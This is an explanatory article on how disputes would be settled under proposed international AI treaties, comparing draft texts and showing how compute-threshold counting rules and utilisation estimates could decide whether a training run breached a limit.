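# Dispute settlement and adjudication in proposed international AI agreements

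## How disputes between states are decided

In international law, dispute settlement is how states resolve disagreements about their obligations to one another, by themselves or with outside help. Researchers and policy groups have proposed treaties that would have governments limit or supervise the development of the most advanced AI systems. Governments that joined such a treaty would sooner or later accuse one another of breaking it, and most of the proposals leave open who would decide these disputes.

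Suppose that states A and B have agreed that nobody on their territory may train an AI model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Training is the stage at which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and the total gives the size of the computation behind a model. A limit of this sort is a compute threshold: an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. (The European Union's AI Act has a real one. It presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.)

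Suppose state A's government learns that a laboratory in state B ran 20,000 chips for 150 days. If each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second and the laboratory achieved 40% of that speed, the run used about $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, slightly over the limit. State B's government denies this and says the laboratory achieved only 30%, which would put the run under the limit, at about $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

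Governments fear what a model can do, and limits on training computation are a proxy for that. Scher and Thiergart (2024) used such a limit in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because they thought the field understood AI safety too poorly to discuss a more direct restriction. One such restriction is a capability threshold, a level of ability above which a rule applies, such as being able to talk an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Finding out whether a model has reached that level requires an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or tends to do. For example, biologists might give it two hundred laboratory problems and grade the answers. The result can depend on the harness, meaning the software, tools and settings around the model. A model with a search engine and fifty attempts at each problem may do far better than the same model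 with neither.

Suppose the agreement between A and B also contains a capability threshold. B's government adds that its own evaluators tested the model and found it well below the threshold. A's government replies that those evaluators tested the model without giving it any tools.

### The available methods

Article 33 of the UN Charter requires the parties to any dispute that could endanger peace to first seek a peaceful solution by means of their own choice. It lists negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement and recourse to regional bodies, and allows other peaceful means. The table omits regional bodies, adds good offices and expert determination, and orders the methods roughly from those in which the two governments keep control to those in which they give it up.

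| Method | Who decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The two governments | Only if they make a binding agreement |
| Good offices | The two governments, once a third party has them talking | As for negotiation |
| Mediation | The two governments, with a mediator's proposals before them | Not unless both accept |
| Conciliation | The two governments, after a commission has looked into the case and suggested terms | Not unless both accept |
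| Inquiry | A commission, on the facts | Usually not, but the parties can agree that it will |
| Expert determination | A specialist or a panel of them, on a technical question | If the parties have agreed that it will |
| Arbitration | A tribunal that the parties help to appoint | Yes |
| Court | Standing judges | Yes |

Negotiation, the first row of the table, settles most disputes, according to the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992), and many treaties let a state turn to a third party only after talks have failed. Talks can be private and quick. B might show A the laboratory's power and scheduling logs, and A might drop the matter. But if the logs would prove A right, B has good reason to prolong the talks and withhold them.

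Good offices help when the two sides have stopped speaking. *A Manual for UN Mediators*, a guide from the UN's training institute, UNITAR, uses the term for anything from direct mediation to passing on a message. A mediator also proposes terms for a settlement. Under the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the early treaties on peaceful settlement, those terms are only advice.

Conciliation adds an investigation by a commission, which hears both sides and suggests a settlement, but can do so without saying who was right. Under the 1961 conciliation rules, as posted by the Institut de Droit International (2017), the commission's president avoids definitive conclusions on disputed facts and formal decisions on points of law unless the parties ask for them. A and B could therefore agree that B will admit inspectors to the laboratory's next run and A will withdraw the accusation, without anyone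 establishing whether the model crossed the limit. That may be enough for two neighbours settling a boundary, but in an AI agreement with thirty members, the other twenty-eight would probably want to know whether the model had crossed it.

Conciliation has the advantage of secrecy, which matters a good deal for AI. Australia and Timor-Leste used it between 2016 and 2018 to reach a signed treaty on their maritime boundary. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations and similar proceedings, supported the process. The conciliators found that their most important conversations were with each government alone. Similarly, B's laboratory might show a conciliator records that it would never show A.

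When states disagree about facts, they can ask a commission of inquiry to establish only those facts. In 1904 Russia's Baltic fleet, looking for Japanese warships, mistakenly attacked British vessels in the North Sea and killed some of those on board. According to the PCA's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry*, Britain and Russia agreed to a five-member commission on 15 November 1904 and received its report on 26 February 1905, just over three months later. These commissions have mostly consisted of senior naval officers and lawyers, since the incidents happened at sea. The PCA has administered only five since 1899, the latest in 1961–62.

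Under the 1907 Hague Convention, an inquiry report states the facts and leaves the parties free to decide what to do about them. States can choose a stricter procedure, such as the one in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, where each side picks two members of a five-member body, preferably from a standing list of experts, and the body's findings of fact are conclusive unless the parties agree otherwise. This is close to expert determination, in which a specialist answers a technical question in place of a judge. Expert determination looks like the natural way to settle whether the figure in the opening case is 30% or 40%, because an engineer with full access to the logs could probably work it out and a panel of diplomats could not.

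Arbitration and courts are both forms of adjudication, in which a third party applies rules to a dispute and makes a binding decision. In an arbitration, the two states would help choose the tribunal and could appoint someone who knows how chips work. They normally cannot appeal if the arbitrators get the law or the facts wrong, and the losing state usually complies voluntarily.

The main court for disputes between states is the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the ICJ. Its founding text, the Centre for International Law's *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), provides for fifteen judges, whom the UN General Assembly and Security Council elect for nine-year terms. They decide by majority. Their judgment is final and binds only the parties, and only in that case. Several of the court's rules would shape an AI dispute:

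- Only states can be parties, so B's government would have to answer for a private laboratory.
- The court may commission an expert opinion from anyone it selects, which partly makes up for a bench of lawyers.
- It may call for documents. If a government refuses, the Statute provides only that the court takes formal note of the refusal.
- Hearings are public unless the court decides otherwise or the parties demand that they be closed.

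### Consent

One state cannot simply take another to court, because an international court or tribunal has jurisdiction (the power to hear a case) only over states that have agreed to it. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), by Switzerland and six other states, sets out four ways to agree. Two states can sign a special agreement to submit a particular dispute, or they can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the court. A state can also make a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance, or accept it after another state has filed a case against it.

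The timing of consent matters more than its form. Once A has made its accusation, B knows what the laboratory's logs contain, and if they look bad, B has no reason to consent. If B consented years earlier, when neither side knew who would accuse whom, it can no longer refuse. A court has compulsory jurisdiction when states have consented in advance, so that one party can start a case without the other's fresh agreement. Under Article 36 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, states can accept this jurisdiction for legal disputes by depositing a declaration with the UN Secretary-General. According to the Court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), a state that does so gains the right to sue other accepting states and agrees to appear if one of them sues it.

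If B still did not appear, A could ask the court to decide in its favour. The court would first have to satisfy itself that it had jurisdiction and that the claim was well founded in fact and law, so A would still need evidence. If B appeared only to contest the court's jurisdiction, the court itself would rule on that.

Seventy-five states, well under half of the UN's members, have accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). They do not include China or the United States, the two countries whose laboratories an AI agreement would most need to cover. China has no entry in the United Nations Treaty Collection's list, and the United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it.

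The declarations are often weaker than the word "compulsory" suggests. Iceland accepts the court's jurisdiction on condition of reciprocity, with limits for disputes about the law of the sea, and only until it gives notice of withdrawal, according to the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, 2026). Canada went further in August 2023, when it narrowed its declaration and began to require at least six months' written notice before another state sues it. In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) regards the combined changes as an effective withdrawal. The notice period supports this view, because it gives a government ample time to rewrite its declaration before the case is filed.

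General declarations accepting a court's jurisdiction are of little use for an AI agreement. If drafters wanted a court or tribunal to make the final decision in disputes, they would have to put that requirement in the agreement itself, so that no state could join without accepting it. They would also have to forbid reservations to it, because states sometimes join a treaty but opt out of its disputes clause. The leading AI powers might not sign such an agreement.

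### Evidence, findings and rulings

Writing on AI agreements discusses verification at length. Good verification would help settle disputes by producing evidence, but someone would still have to decide them. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. For a limit on training, they discuss records of what each chip has been doing, and partial re-runs of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. In the opening case, the evidence might be an inspectors' report that the laboratory's chips most likely ran at between 36% and 41% of full speed.

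A treaty body would then have to decide whether that range means B has met its obligations. Member states often vote on this decision, called a compliance finding. The run is under the limit at 36% but over it at 41%, so the members would have to decide how sure they need to be before making a finding. Some of them would be B's allies or customers.

Adjudication decides the parties' rights and what B must do. A tribunal is not bound by the conclusions of the earlier steps. It could accept every figure in the inspectors' report and still rule for B because the agreement exempts part of the run, or because the council made its finding without giving B a hearing.

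The Chemical Weapons Convention separates dispute settlement from fact-finding and enforcement. Its article on disputes provides for consultation, help from the treaty's Executive Council and, if both sides consent, referral to the ICJ. That article does not affect the treaty's provisions on fact-finding or on measures to restore compliance, including sanctions. A state can therefore be inspected and penalized under the treaty without having agreed to let the ICJ decide the dispute.

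### Four kinds of question

A dispute between states A and B over whether B broke the agreement involves four separate questions, and the person best placed to answer one may be badly suited to answer another.

The states disagree about what the agreement means by "training". After the main run, B's laboratory spent several more weeks improving the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the laboratory rewards good results. If those weeks count as training, the total rises, possibly above the limit even on B's figures. Settling this takes ordinary legal interpretation rather than measurement. Someone has to read the agreement, consider what its drafters intended and give a reading that will also apply to later cases.

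The states disagree about whether the measured figure was 30% or 40%, and for how many days. These questions have a true answer, but access and technique are considerable obstacles to finding it for AI training.

They also disagree about whether a judgement was sound. B's evaluators concluded that the model was below the capability threshold, and A thinks the harness was too weak to support that conclusion. Competent people can disagree about the same test results, especially since the science of evaluations is, as Scher and Thiergart put it, still in its early stages. A reviewer would have to choose between repeating the evaluation and asking only whether B's evaluators acted reasonably. Lawyers call this choice the standard of review, meaning how far a reviewing body substitutes its own judgement for that of the body it reviews. The choice could easily determine whether B wins.

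A and B also disagree about the remedy. A wants B to delete the model, but B offers at most to count more carefully next time. Law can narrow the range of answers, but much of this is bargaining, which a conciliator may handle better than a judge.

Article 36 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, in the Centre for International Law text, lists four kinds of dispute over which states can accept the court's jurisdiction in advance. These are the interpretation of a treaty, any question of international law, the existence of a fact that would amount to a breach, and the nature or extent of the reparation. Disputes about meaning, measurement and consequences fit these categories, but a dispute about whether an expert's judgement was sound has no category of its own. A court would have to treat it either as a question of law, about the standard of care the agreement demanded of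 one state's evaluators, or as a question of fact, about whether the model could do the dangerous thing. Answering the question of law would not settle whether the model was dangerous. To answer the question of fact, the judges would have to find their own experts and then decide whether to believe them over the state's evaluators.

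## What proposals for AI agreements say about disputes

Researchers and campaigners have been drafting treaties on advanced AI since at least 2023, and governments have signed a few agreements of their own. These texts differ considerably on who, if anyone, would decide the dispute between A and B.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that had appeared since 2023. The table below compares three texts that the paper discusses and one other draft. The sample is small, and three of the four texts come from people who fear a catastrophe from AI.

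*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a short treaty, drafted with Akash Wasil, that would ban AI systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the opening example. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines a broad treaty of aims and principles. Separate agreements, called protocols, would add the detailed obligations, and the first protocol would cover AI safety.

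The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of European states that works on human rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The remaining text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would forbid states from developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

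| Text | Date | Who decides | Does the decision bind? | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | The states in dispute | Only what they agree | None | None |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues (safety protocol) | 2024 | An "adjudicator" | No, it recommends action to a political council | None | None |
| Council of Europe | 2024 | The states in dispute, with help from the other parties if they want it | Only what they agree | None | None |
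| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Online by December 2025 | A council of fifteen states, by majority | Apparently, since the council can order remedies | 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, 5 days to answer it, none for the decision | None |

Two of the four texts name a body other than the disputing states to decide disputes, and only one of those bodies, the fifteen-state council, could issue orders. No text sets a deadline for the decision itself or provides for an appeal.

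The count excludes four more texts because their dispute provisions are unconfirmed. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, one of the models for Miotti's draft, would create an international commission, reserve training above $10^{23}$ FLOP for a joint laboratory, and prohibit training altogether above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* is a 2024 plan that Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote for the campaign group ControlAI. The count would rise if either text includes a tribunal.

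Scholefield and colleagues also propose a treaty. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A government that thought the institutes had paused its laboratory's work without good reason would need somewhere to take its complaint.

The fourth is the agreement that created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds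 Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Searches in English and Chinese found no text of the agreement. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, meant to promote cooperation and the safe and fair development of AI. Its summary mentions neither a dispute clause nor any limit on training. If the agreement contains no such limit, disputes between members are more likely to concern budgets and membership than the amount of computation a laboratory uses for training.

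### Disputes left to the parties

If A and B had joined Miotti's treaty, Article XII would require them to consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. B could therefore prolong the talks for as long as it liked.

The wording clearly comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which contains nearly the same sentence in *Article XIV* and which Miotti names as one of the draft's sources. Miotti's version omits the article's references to the convention's own organs and to the ICJ, and refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter.

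Dropping the ICJ changes little, because two states that both want a ruling from it can sign a special agreement to get one. Losing the treaty organs matters more, because under the Chemical Weapons Convention A could take its complaint to an existing Executive Council, and Miotti's draft creates no such body. Article VI of the draft only obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith over an international agency that would verify compliance, do research and adjust the compute limits, and it does not mention disputes.

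A could still complain through the draft's hotline between national leaders or at its conference, held in Geneva at least once a year. The draft also obliges each party to report to the UN Security Council anyone it suspects of developing a highly dangerous system. The United States and China, the countries most likely to be accused, can each veto action there, so a report against a laboratory in either country would probably lead nowhere.

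Miotti's draft would also ban human-level AI, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, and defines it by performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Two governments could disagree about whether a model met that definition, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

Article 29 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires parties in a dispute to seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including the Conference of the Parties, in which every party is represented. The conference can help them reach a friendly settlement and make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. The Council's Secretary General convenes the conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, requests it, so a complaining state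 cannot convene it alone.

The weak clause matters less here because the convention would barely apply to the opening dispute. It exempts national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. Supervision is largely domestic. Each state must set up an independent body to oversee compliance, and people whose rights an AI system has harmed complain to their own authorities. States report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. A state can withdraw on three to four months' notice, even during a dispute.

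### Proposals with a deciding body

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose five institutions for their safety protocol: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency that sets standards and monitors states, a joint laboratory and an adjudicator. The adjudicator would hear disputes between states. It would also hear cases from places that lack adequate law, for instance on who must pay for damage. In both roles it would apply existing international law and any new rules the council adopted.

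This body would give the council its findings and recommend remedies or penalties, and the council would decide on enforcement. Because its decisions would not bind anyone, it would be closer to a commission of inquiry reporting to a committee of governments than to an adjudicator in the usual sense, despite its name. In the opening case, the adjudicator might conclude that the laboratory had broken the limit and recommend a penalty, but B's allies on the council could still vote against it.

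The division of labour between the agency and the adjudicator is also unclear. The agency, too, would recommend enforcement when a state failed to comply, but to the member states rather than the council. The outline has no rule about whose view should prevail if the agency thought B had broken the rules and the adjudicator disagreed. It also doesn't specify who would sit as adjudicator or whether A could start a case without B's consent. These gaps are understandable because the outline covers each institution in only a few lines.

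Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree about how risky a type of system is. A tribunal that applied this principle to disputes about measurement would use the top of the inspectors' range, 41% of full speed, and find against B.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the most developed dispute procedure. A state concerned about another state's compliance would notify that state and inform the executive council of a new international agency. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar answer, and the draft halves that because digital developments spread so quickly. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied, it could ask the council to help adjudicate. It could also request a challenge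 inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the suspect site. The council could hold closed technical sessions before it decided.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on this council, and all the states in the treaty would elect ten more. Each member would have one vote and none would have a veto, so the others could outvote the United States or China. Neither the article on disputes nor the one on the council would stop an accused member from voting on its own case. (The table leaves out a separate draft that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the book's two authors work, published in November 2025. Its council has a different membership.)

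If the council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make B give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres. The drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law". Governments seem unlikely to give such powers to a simple majority without an appeal or a rule about conflicts of interest.

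Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, make the most ambitious case for adjudication, but they would use it to judge the behaviour of AI systems. They want these systems to respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right to life. A convention would list the rights. An AI's behaviour would count as acceptable if and only if a designated system of adjudication would judge it acceptable.

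Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that developers use past rulings to train AI systems to predict how adjudicators would rule and to discard any plan the adjudicators would probably reject, so few cases would reach them. The duties would fall mainly on the organisations that build AI, and the proposal does not specify who would settle a dispute between A and B. Accurate rulings would matter more under this arrangement, because a mistaken one could affect the conduct of every system trained on it. The proposal covers civilian AI but not military systems.

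### Why drafters leave the question open

Literature reviews also give dispute settlement little space. Scholefield and colleagues examine five processes that an agreement would depend on: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification, and giving states incentives to comply. An earlier review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023) sorts proposed AI institutions into seven models, from bodies that build scientific consensus to bodies that distribute AI's benefits. None of the seven is a court or tribunal, and the closest is a body that enforces standards or restrictions.

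Most of these texts are early drafts, but that may not fully explain why they don't send disputes to a tribunal. Miotti offers the treaty as a template, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its numbers as guesses. Yet both texts are detailed elsewhere. Miotti names the city where the parties would meet every year, and the other draft specifies the network speed, 25 gigabits per second, above which separate chips can count as one cluster. A clause sending disputes to a tribunal could have been just as short. The Council of Europe's finished convention also leaves disputes to the parties, in much the same terms as Miotti's draft, even though the Council's member states already accept the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights.

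A preoccupation with verification probably explains more. The main job of the agency in Miotti's draft would be to verify that states were keeping their promises. If inspectors can establish exactly what happened, a tribunal may seem unnecessary. That may be nearly true for counting chips, but it is much less true for evaluations, because changing a prompt can significantly alter the result, as Scholefield and colleagues note. They also report the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

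Better access would not remove the problem, because some tests require security clearance or deep access to a model, and a country's institute may be able to run those only on models from its own laboratories. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues have pointed out that countries would then have to accept one another's results. A refuses to do this when it complains about the weak harness.

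Experts also disagree about which side should bear the burden of proof, a question that more thorough inspection cannot settle. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers would have to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. If an evaluation were inconclusive, B would be cleared under Righetti's assumption but found at fault under Miotti and Wasil's.

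Drafters also borrow from arms control treaties, which often rely more on consultation and inspection than on courts. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, another of Miotti's sources, has no article on disputes. Two proposals took different provisions from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti took its sentence about negotiation, while *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* took its executive council and let that council find violations.

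The last explanation is that drafters expect the great powers to refuse binding adjudication. This expectation is reasonable, since neither China nor the United States accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, likens their rivalry over AI to the Cold War. For similar reasons, some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues doubt that any treaty is feasible soon.

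This explanation, however, is a weak account of why the draft treaties omit a tribunal. Miotti asks the United States and China to give up all AI above $10^{24}$ FLOP, including military AI, and someone willing to propose that would not hesitate to propose an arbitrator. The explanation is more plausible for the Council of Europe's convention, because governments had to agree on every clause and gave themselves wide exemptions for security and defence. The convention itself gives no reason for its dispute clause.

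The four texts include a body to decide disputes only where they also create a standing agency. This pattern holds within the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose framework convention would begin with only a conference of member states and whose safety protocol would add both the agency and the adjudicator. Only they explain the delay, saying that negotiating new institutions could hold up the first agreement. Four texts are limited evidence, but they suggest that drafters see dispute settlement as part of the institution and postpone the two together.

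### Whether the question can wait

States could reasonably wait to set up a tribunal, since most disputes are settled through negotiation. An agreement to share information and report large training runs would be useful even if nobody could rule on a breach, and a fight over a tribunal might prevent states from reaching one.

The rules are also unsettled. Under Miotti's treaty, the parties would review its main threshold at least once a year, and researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. A tribunal that took two years to decide a dispute over B's training run might apply a limit that states had long since replaced. Worse, a ruling today on what makes an evaluation adequate might entrench a standard that evaluators would soon consider badly flawed.

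These are better arguments against detailed procedures than against having any dispute clause. Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves note that framework conventions typically include a way to resolve disputes, as the 1985 framework treaty on the ozone layer did. UNEP's *Article 11* reproduces that treaty's clause, which starts with negotiation and then lets the parties jointly seek good offices or mediation. A state may also declare, on joining or later, that it accepts arbitration or another listed procedure as compulsory. States that disliked arbitration could join without making the declaration, so the treaty did not have to wait for them. An AI treaty could copy this clause almost word for word, but it would do little for one party to a dispute unless the other had also opted in. Declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction have the same limitation.

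Leaving dispute settlement to a later protocol also has drawbacks. The protocol would bind only the states that join it, so a government with something to hide could stay out. Under Miotti's draft, the ban would apply as soon as the treaty took effect, but the talks on an agency would have no deadline. If one state accused another of breaking the ban in the first year, the Security Council would be the only body with any power to act.

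A vague dispute clause matters more when an accusation can lead to the use of force. The Council of Europe's convention relies on reports and discussion, so its members can probably manage with such a clause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* permits force. It treats any unauthorised AI development that exceeds its limits, even slightly, as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state with "credible evidence" of such an attempt may take protective action as a last resort, and in an emergency it need not try sanctions first. That state decides for itself whether the evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency. State A could therefore destroy state B's data centre based on an estimate that the chips ran at between 36% and 41% of full speed, and the treaty's council would review the attack only afterwards.

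## Deciding whether a model crossed a threshold

Drafters often choose numerical limits hoping to avoid arguments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect quantitative caps to pre-empt disputes about "differing interpretations of qualitative language". Their draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training runs (any further training after a model's first and usually largest run) above $10^{23}$ FLOP. *Article IV* of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the same two limits.

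With a numerical threshold, governments don't have to argue about what makes a model "large", but they can still disagree about which operations count toward the total and how many the laboratory performed.

### Which operations count

Suppose that A and B have joined the MIRI agreement and that B's laboratory trains a model with 20 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The training text comes to 8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens the total $C$ is

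$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (20 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) = 9.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The run is 4% under the limit. The laboratory then spends $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP on post-training, which is under the separate post-training limit. Together the two runs use $1.02 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is over the first limit, so whether B broke the agreement depends on whether they count as one run.

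The draft's definitions support B. They define post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", which makes it a second run with its own limit. A can reply by citing the drafters' commentary, which describes the thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI. According to the commentary, the lower limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement, so that nobody could greatly improve an old, powerful model. On that view, B's new model gets no separate allowance for post-training. A could add that B's reading would let a laboratory follow the main run with ten post-training runs of $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each and nearly double the total without breaking a limit.

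A seems to have the better argument about purpose, and B the better argument about wording. International law requires interpreters to consider both, so a tribunal could defensibly rule for either side.

The draft also has a rule for number formats. Chips commonly do arithmetic on numbers that are 8, 16 or 32 bits long, and they process shorter numbers faster. Inspectors would count either the operations as performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a laboratory could not lower its count by using 8-bit numbers. But the draft does not say how many 16-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation. It rates the power of chips by multiplying speed by bit length, and if the same conversion applied to training, a 32-bit operation would count double. The main run alone would then total $1.008 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if 5% of its operations used 32-bit numbers.

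The total also depends on whether it includes repeated calculations and the computation used to generate training text. To save memory, laboratories often discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed, which can add about a third to the operations the chips perform. The formula above leaves out these repeated operations, although the draft bases its measure on the number of operations "done". Laboratories also train models on text written by other models. If a model with 200 billion parameters wrote a trillion tokens for B's laboratory, it would use about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Under the MIRI definition, generating this text is not training, because it adjusts no parameters.

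| What counts toward the limit | Total (FLOP) | Over $10^{24}$? |
|---|---|---|
| Main run, by the formula | $0.96 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| Main run and post-training | $1.02 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |
| Main run, with all repeated calculations | $1.28 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |
| Main run, post-training and the writing of training text | $1.42 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |

Everyone in this example reported honestly and measured correctly, yet the highest total is almost 50% above the lowest, entirely because the counting rules differ.

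### Estimating the total from the hardware

A's government may not believe B's figures for parameters and tokens. An inspector could instead work from the chips. The MIRI draft measures computing power in units of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia makes, which can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second (989 TFLOP/s). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the inspector also has to estimate utilisation, the share of that maximum speed that the training achieved. For 1,000 chips running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the total is

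$$1{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \times 0.40 \approx 1.03 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At 35% utilisation, the total is $0.90 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below the limit, while the other figure is above it. The total reaches the limit at 39% utilisation.

Other small errors have the same effect. If the chips were idle for one of the thirty days, the total at 40% utilisation would fall below the limit. The number format matters much more. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so an inspector who guessed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two. Even careful people overlook the utilisation assumption. Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations, which is right only if the chips run at full speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 18 days.

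Estimates made from outside a data centre are much less accurate. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest converting a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but they warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. An excess of 2 or 3% is far too small for an intelligence agency to establish by monitoring power use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues also think that inspectors visiting a data centre would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorised run.

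The MIRI draft tries to prevent this problem by requiring inspectors to approve any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP before it starts. The state must first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Under this rule, B's laboratory would have had to declare its 8 trillion tokens in advance, and the inspectors could have compared the two methods of counting during the run. Advance approval means that many disputes arise before anyone has been accused of a violation, but it does not help with a run that B never declared.

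### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years in a dispute of this kind. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for their training limits.

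Neither side could put instruments next to the other's bombs, so each listened from a distance. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, and seismologists express their strength as a magnitude, $m_b$. The magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield $Y$ in kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, a later calibration gave

$$m_b = 4.48 + 0.79 \log_{10} Y.$$

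A test of exactly 150 kilotons would register a magnitude of about 6.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

Analysts first derived the relationship between seismic magnitude and yield from American tests in Nevada, whose yields the US government had declassified (Evernden and Marsh 1987). But the crust and upper mantle beneath Nevada absorb more of the waves' energy than those beneath Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a stronger distant signal in Kazakhstan. Analysts who applied the Nevada formula without a correction would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test there. If they missed a bias of 0.3 in magnitude, for example, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 360 kilotons.

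Everyone involved knew a bias existed but disagreed about its size. The Reagan administration told Congress in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had probably violated the 150-kiloton limit. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the treaty in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which cited Soviet tests whose central yield estimates were well above the limit. The paper reported that the administration would not support ratification unless the Soviets accepted better verification.

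Seismologists who made a large correction for geology reached a different conclusion. They estimated that the seven biggest Soviet tests of this type between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. The clustering is good evidence that the Soviets were observing some limit, because a government that ignored the cap would have little reason to stop at the same size seven times. But only a correct value for the bias could show that the limit was 150 kilotons.

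The negotiators had foreseen the difficulty. The treaty's protocol provided for the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of a few tests for calibration, but only after ratification. The United States refused to ratify without better verification, so neither side received the data that would have improved verification.

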